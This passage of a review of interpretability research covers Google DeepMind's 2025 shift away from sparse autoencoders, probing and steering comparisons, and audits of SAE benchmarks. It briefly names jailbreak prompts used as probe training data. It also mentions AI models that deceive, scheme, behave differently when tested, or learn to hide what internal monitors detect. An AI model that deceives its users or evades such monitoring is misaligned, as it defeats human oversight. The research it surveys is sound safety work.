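In March 2025, the same month Anthropic published its attribution graph papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in a blog post that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had released Gemma Scope only eight months earlier. The post combined a new experiment with the team's interpretation of other groups' results.

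Smith and colleagues had put much of their effort into SAEs without a reliable way to tell how well SAEs worked. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. The team therefore looked for a downstream task that had an objective score, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs seemed likely to outperform simpler methods.

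### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

A probe can do well on such a task by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that separates the two groups in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. If all the harmful examples happened to end in a full stop, for instance, a probe could learn to detect full stops. A linear probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it has many such patterns to choose from. Smith's team expected that a probe built from a few SAE latents would have to rely on the main concepts involved, such as danger or violence, and would therefore hold up better on unfamiliar data. To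 test this, they trained the probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another with different sources and disguises:

| | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", two role-play prompts, a computer-generated suffix | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
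| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count the words, ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals, list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The instructions in the third row work because counting the words in a bomb recipe doesn't help anyone build a bomb. When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

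For an activation $x$ with latent values $f_i$, the two kinds of probe calculate

$$\text{linear probe} = b + w \cdot x, \qquad \text{SAE probe} = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i,$$

where $S$ is a set of $k$ latents and training fits the weights and $b$. One way to choose $S$ is to take the latents whose average values differ most between harmful and harmless training prompts. The team also tried a regression that penalises the use of many latents, with similar results. It applied the probes at layer 20, usually taking the highest value over all the tokens in the prompt.

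With $k = 1$, the SAE probe uses a single latent, which reads one fixed direction. The researchers can therefore only pick the most useful direction in the dictionary, while the linear probe can use any direction. Nobody would expect a single latent to beat the linear probe on the training data, and the team was mainly interested in the results on the shifted data.

### What the probes scored

Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data.

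The best single latent could not fit even the training data well. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and probes with about 20 were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind as the training data. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers were disappointed and checked whether they had given SAEs a fair chance. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, but not on its own answers, so they might have missed features that matter in conversations. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Neither resetting some latents before fine-tuning nor adding prompts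 from the probing task made a clear difference, but the team suspected that its measurements were too noisy to show small improvements.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation. These probes were free to use any direction, so they show how much relevant information the SAE had lost:

| SAE | AUC lost, training data | AUC lost, test data of the same kind | AUC lost, shifted data |
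|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 lowers the linear probe's score from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe would rank a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about 1 in 20 pairs instead of 1 in 1,000. I think this is the experiment's clearest evidence against SAEs, because it does not depend on the assumption that a few latents should be enough.

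### Mistakes in the training data

SAEs did help the team find problems in the data. One of the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before running the experiment.

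Without the clean-up, the linear probes would probably have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on the shifted data, so SAEs contributed to the probes' higher score. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this but thought they could have found the problems in other ways with more time. They also pointed out that researchers can use an SAE for one model to check data intended for another, since the faults are in the data.

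### Probing on 113 datasets

One experiment on one concept is weak evidence by itself, but a larger study had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. They compared public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with five kinds of ordinary probe.

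With so many SAEs and settings, some SAE probe will do best on any given test by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, then recorded its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under normal conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

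The team then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the training labels. None of these changes gave SAEs a meaningful advantage on average. On eight tasks with shifted test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

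Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni's team tried to find out why its own results differed. Anthropic had used a single dataset and had taken each latent's highest value over the whole text, instead of reading only the last token. When Kantamneni's team used the highest values on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The team then let the baselines use the whole text too, by training a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

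The study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvements in reconstruction and sparsity had produced no clear gain on these tasks, which bears directly on whether a laboratory should keep designing better SAEs.

SAEs again did better at exposing faulty data. One latent seemed to disagree with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences it flagged were mislabelled. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences put the share of wrong labels at 25%. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because a single latent has little capacity to fit labelling errors. But the researchers also found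 mislabelled sentences using logistic regression once they looked for them. Similarly, in a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE latent first revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, but an ordinary probe could have revealed this too.

### Steering, unlearning and deception

Probing tests only detection, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, using 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o mini wrote example texts expressing each concept. The researchers then steered Gemma 2 models towards the concept while the models responded to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

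The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = 1.5,$$

but a zero on any of them makes the total zero. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing the Golden Gate Bridge into every sentence until the text stops making sense. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
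|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the authors' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAEs' shortfall in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used their training examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that SAEs' poor performance is at least partly due to automated labelling, which tends to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Even so, 0.917 is only slightly better than the result from counting words, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Linear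 probes, which did well at detection, were worse than SAEs at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They report that SAEs can come close to LoRA's performance on AxBench if researchers use a supervised procedure to choose and label the latents. This suggests that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than the original test had found. The result doesn't restore the case for SAEs as a method that needs no labelled data, and LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original results.

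Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models with questions about biology relevant to weapons. Suppressing a single biology latent could remove the answers to some questions with few side effects. Setting the latent to zero had no useful effect, so they set it to a negative value. To cover more topics, they had to suppress several latents at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later argued for the approach, but with latents' values fixed only under certain conditions.

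Smith and colleagues mention only briefly that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes did better.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. They would keep using SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour. They said that SAEs were not useless and that not everyone else should stop working on them. But they speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, because so much effort made sense only if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which they now thought unlikely. They extended this judgement to transcoders and other SAE-based methods.

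The team's own probing results would not have been enough to change its priorities. It also considered the studies of probing, steering and unlearning, known faults such as feature absorption, and the lack of convincing successes. Most cases where SAEs had beaten a good baseline involved narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and suggest hypotheses about text datasets.

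These studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind post and Kantamneni's paper, and Conmy co-wrote both the post and the unlearning paper. Researchers who had spent a year building SAEs had little reason to want them to fail, however. Most of the tests also used Gemma models and Gemma Scope. The overlap does not make the results wrong, but a weakness peculiar to Gemma Scope could have affected several of them at once. Kantamneni's replication on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from another group, is the best evidence against that explanation.

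The team then planned to study how related models differ, what happens inside models deliberately trained to deceive, and how reasoning models work. It advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend less time on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that limit their performance on real tasks. It named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

### Whether a perfect SAE should have won

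After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues were less sure that they had tested what they meant to test. They offered several possible explanations:

- Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.
- The concepts might be there, but the SAEs might have learned them badly or missed some of them.
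- An SAE might represent the accidental patterns just as clearly as the real ones, so that a probe restricted to a few latents would have no reason to prefer the real ones.

The team guessed that all of these played a part. Better training could fix badly learned concepts, but it would not help if the reason for expecting SAE probes to generalise better was mistaken. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly thought that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

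Sam Marks, who had worked on circuits made of SAE latents, pressed this point in an exchange that he copied to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He thought that even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, they might not give probes that generalise much better. In his view, the experiment had tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. He suggested a fairer test, in which a person reads the latents' descriptions and chooses which ones the probe may use.

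Kantamneni's team had tried something similar on three of its shifted tasks, using OpenAI's o1 model to judge which latents were relevant. Reducing the probe to the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were small compared with the AUC the probes had lost on the shifted data, so accidental patterns were not the main problem in those cases.

Nanda answered that the accumulated failures, the known faults and the scarcity of good applications had changed his mind, not one experiment. But he still counted the experiment against SAEs. People want to detect harmful intent, and he would have been content if SAE probes had performed nearly as well as linear probes. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concept, or that the model had no such concept.

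Another problem with the task is that the linear probe was almost perfect, so an SAE could at best have matched it. One commenter on the original post also argued that the model's concept of "harmful intent" might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. An SAE that had found the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's definition, even though the model's concept might be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The commenter proposed using the probes to predict whether the model would refuse.

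I find Marks's objection persuasive but limited in scope. The experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but good evidence about whether to use an SAE to detect a known concept when labelled examples are available. The second finding matters more for a monitoring system, and the team based its decision mostly on it. It is still unclear how often researchers will need to find things for which they have no labels.

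Marks and Nanda disagreed about that too. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of it lay in cases where people know what they want to remove but cannot collect data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. His team had used SAE latents to remove the gender information without labelled examples of gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks conceded that this made the example less impressive. Someone replying in the thread asked whether such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into making the data as into interpretability.

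### The pragmatic statement of December 2025

Nine months later, the Google DeepMind team explained its thinking more fully in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It would now work on problems it considered important for a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

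The team recommends that each project have a distant goal and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that indicates progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering vectors first, and to use complicated ones only if those fail. It still welcomes projects driven by curiosity, but recommends checking after about two weeks whether they have led to anything testable.

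SAEs were the main cautionary example. The team had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but in hindsight it did not know what those improvements meant in practice. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what people could do with an SAE that had half the error. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team made progress when it asked what it could do with SAEs. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than probes and steering vectors when people already knew which concept they wanted. The statement again cites an exception, a study of classifiers for personal information in which SAEs did better overall, though not on English-only data.

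Another of the team's examples was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple steering vector worked and SAEs did no better.

Later in December the same team released Gemma Scope 2. The release was consistent with the March post, which had said that SAEs would stay in use, and a public suite helps people who want to use them for exploration. The new suite also drew on ideas tested in the March post, including fine-tuning on chat data and a penalty on latents that fire too often. Still, it was a very large project for a method with a lower priority.

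### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on 5 December. He argued that researchers should still try to understand networks completely, because it may sometimes be hard to tell from the outside why a model behaves as it does, including whether it is scheming against its users. He added that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when models change, which they probably will before AGI.

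Gao agreed with Google DeepMind that a field needs ways to measure progress, but he thought ambitious interpretability already had them. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. He wrote that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests. He took this to mean there was plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could take it as a reason to work on something else.

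Gao's main evidence of progress was his own team's work on circuit sparsity, which trains new models with simpler internal connections. The 26 attention heads in the 2022 indirect object circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a stricter form of ablation, taking averages from all kinds of text instead of only sentences built on the task's templates. But these models were built to be easier to understand, and Gao could only guess that the technique would extend to existing ones. He hoped for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

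A critic in the comments doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, even in principle. The critic argued that such a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The critic also asked how ambitious research differs from pragmatic research if it settles for strong but incomplete arguments. Another commenter replied, in effect, that ambitious work may stay useful for longer. If developers train a model against a signal from its internals, the model may learn to hide what the signal detects, and people with a deeper understanding would be better placed to notice.

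One risk of the pragmatic approach is that a study may look like a failure if it reveals how a model represents something but doesn't improve any score. Studying a model's internals usually takes more work than writing a prompt, but the new approach holds both to the same standard. One commenter on the December statement argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one. David Bau, whom the team thanked for comments on its draft, wrote a response called *In Defense of Curiosity*. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged that its own members disagreed about how much basic science to do, and it wanted some of the field to continue with it. But it thought that the average researcher already leaned too far in that direction.

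Both sides can cite some history. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for other kinds of language model, which few people could have planned. This lends some support to curiosity-driven research, though not to SAEs in particular.

### What other laboratories chose

No other major group made the same announcement. Anthropic kept building on sparse dictionaries with its attribution graphs, an approach that Gao described as giving up some rigour to work on the largest models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that people cannot stop the progress of AI but can steer it. The company's researchers also used a plain steering vector when it was enough, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, so their practice was closer to Google DeepMind's than the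 labels "ambitious" and "pragmatic" suggest.

Gao's group at OpenAI worked on models with sparse circuits. He stressed that his essay was a personal opinion and did not necessarily represent the interpretability team's views.

Goodfire, a company founded to do interpretability, has the most to lose if the ambitious view is wrong. Its *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and expects that engineers will be able to design powerful systems that people understand. Tom McGrath, who discussed the company's research in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, was among the first to question the March announcement. He said he cared more about the goal than about SAEs, and that only methods that work without labels can teach researchers something really new. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive,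 Eric Ho, described using SAEs to separate overlapping features, editing models one feature at a time, and applying interpretability to the Arc Institute's models of DNA.

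## Audits of the shared sparse-autoencoder benchmark

Researchers who design SAEs need a quick way to tell whether a new design is an improvement. In March 2025, a group that included Lin, Bloom, Conmy and Nanda published a common set of tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Many earlier papers on new designs had mainly reported how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. Karvonen's team used an extreme example to show why this is not enough. An SAE with unlimited width could have a separate latent for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

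### Eight measures

SAEBench scores each SAE in eight ways:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can use a latent's label to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept such as sentiment |
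| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays off because a more specific one fires instead |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
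| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one category harms only the probe for that category |

Loss recovered compares the model's prediction error, or loss, in three conditions: normally ($H_{\text{orig}}$), with the SAE's reconstruction ($H^{*}$), and with the activation set to zero ($H_0$):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

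If these losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the score is 0.95, which looks excellent even though the SAE has raised the model's loss by a quarter.

In RAVEL, a typical edit copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone.

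SCR turns Marks's experiment with the profession classifier into a score. Researchers train a probe on texts in which profession and gender always go together, switch off the latents most associated with gender, and measure how much the probe improves on balanced data.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than the others at reconstruction, but they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their advantage grew with dictionary width.

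Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. The team kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover varied criteria. The tasks can help researchers choose between SAEs only if better SAEs score higher on them.

### Training the same SAE twice

If SAEs find the features that a model really uses, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should produce mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

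Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with more latents overlapped less.

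Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but some unmatched ones also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for detection. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds, the numbers that set the random starting weights, and described its training as robust to the seed. Other work on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred across seeds. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than TopK.

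Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. They think another group's reported match between latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope probably depends on this shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that stable latents account for most of a sparse autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, different runs recovered the same small region of activation space but divided it into different latents.

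This defence works better for an SAE as a whole than for a particular latent. A Neuronpedia page or a node in an attribution graph refers to one numbered latent, which another training run might not have produced. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the model's features.

### Partly random SAEs

Another way to test a score is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing, where there is little or nothing to find. In 2025, Heap and others trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average scores in several settings were similar to those for trained transformers, so those scores need not reflect anything the model has learned. Some of the structure the SAEs find could come from the text itself. For example, even a random transformer starts from the same vector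 each time "Paris" appears, so a latent could learn to detect that word.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used ordinary trained language models but made part of the SAE random. They built three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only what makes each latent fire.
- With a frozen encoder, random directions determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
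- With a soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The best baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, the first with a frozen decoder and the second with a soft-frozen one. The scores are averages over three seeds for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that shares its limit on active latents across a batch of tokens.

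| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

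The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can move a long way towards a feature. Suppose a latent starts at right angles to a feature. It cannot line up with the feature exactly, but a mixture of 0.8 of its starting direction and 0.6 of the feature's direction stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

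Korznikov's team also tested a stricter limit. At a similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score was 0.64. The team suggests that a large dictionary raises probing scores. The test picks the best latent for each concept, and among 73,728 latents some will fit by chance.

In a later layer of the same model, trained SAEs had editing scores of about 0.51, and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In principle, an edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, with 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone. Scores this close to 0.5 therefore provide little information about any of these SAEs.

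### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

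In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

TopK's success on artificial data may not carry over to language models. On real activations, its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one, and Korznikov's team concluded that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data. TopK was also the less stable design in Paulo and Belrose's tests, which would be surprising if it reliably found a model's true features. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text, but the experiment still shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the features.

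### How large a difference has to be

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored. It examines SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretation, and two forms of sparse probing. The original form uses five datasets, and the one the developers added later uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's study.

Chanin ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. Since the SAE stayed the same, any variation in its score was noise. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before a researcher can be 95% confident that they differ:

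$$\text{minimum reliable difference} = t \times s \times \sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ comes from a standard statistical table and accounts for five runs giving only a rough estimate of $s$.

For the original probing test with one latent, $s$ is 0.009, so two SAEs' scores must differ by at least 3.93 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035 to show which is better. A difference of 0.03, such as between 0.72 and 0.75, is too small. The gap between Korznikov's trained SAE and the frozen decoder was also about 0.03, but this threshold does not apply directly because those figures are averages over three seeds for different SAEs.

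Averaging several runs lowers the minimum. For three runs of each SAE, Chanin gives a multiplier of about 1.6, but his formula gives 2.27, which would make the minimum 0.020 in this example.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
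| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

### Two measures that fail

Because a measure can give the same result every time and still be wrong, Chanin tested whether scores rise as an SAE trains, using 28 versions of each of four SAEs saved during training. With 500 latents switched off, the SCR and TPP scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. With SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the SCR score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

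He also used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark that he and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released in 2026. It generates activations from 16,384 known feature directions. To imitate language, it makes some features much more common than others and arranges many of them in trees, where a specific feature can appear only if its more general parent does. Because the true features are known, researchers can directly measure how closely an SAE's latents match them.

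Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and compared their benchmark scores with how closely each SAE matched the true features. Probing scores correlated positively with this match, but TPP's correlation was about zero at the standard setting. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores with 500 latents. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

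The other measures do not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each, and recorded 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the versions that were clearly larger than noise. Four of those seven measure reconstruction or the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are the combined RAVEL score and the scores for probing on the 113 datasets with one latent and with five. For SCR with 10 latents, a different version scored best on each of the three seeds.

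Chanin considers probing on the 113 datasets the most reliable measure, because it has little noise and separates different SAE designs well. However, his synthetic test used its own probing tasks, so it supports sparse probing in general more than this collection of datasets. Those tasks also became too easy with 16 latents, when nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their true match scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

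The audit weakens part of SAEBench's original result, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, though Chanin did not audit the absorption measure. SAEBench's broader finding that reconstruction is not enough does not depend on SCR or TPP, and Korznikov's synthetic test independently supports it.

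### What a high score can establish

A high benchmark score is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found a model's features, though the latents may still be meaningful. In another test, Chanin compared a Gemma Scope SAE with two damaged versions. One had a shuffled decoder, so each latent wrote in the wrong direction. The other had random weights throughout but the same average number of active latents.

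| SAE | Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | Automated interpretation | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The random SAE did much worse than the original on all three. Shuffling the decoder did not affect probing or interpretation, because those tests depend only on when latents fire. This helps explain Korznikov's results. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its latents may respond to real properties of the text even though their decoder directions are random.

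Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Researchers can also test a claim about a particular latent directly, without relying on a benchmark score. For example, Lindsey's team replaced Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A defender of SAEs could object that testing latents one at a time is unfair because latents represent features in groups. Korznikov's team answers that people label and steer individual latents, and that trained SAEs had only a modest advantage even when a probe used five latents. The best baseline scored 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained SAEs, depending on the model, layer and design. But in five of the six cases this gap was wider than with one latent, which gives the objection some support.

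An editing score can show that a latent is useful for control without showing how the unedited model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers patched a direction with two parts. One part correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer by a route the model did not normally use.

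### Proposed repairs

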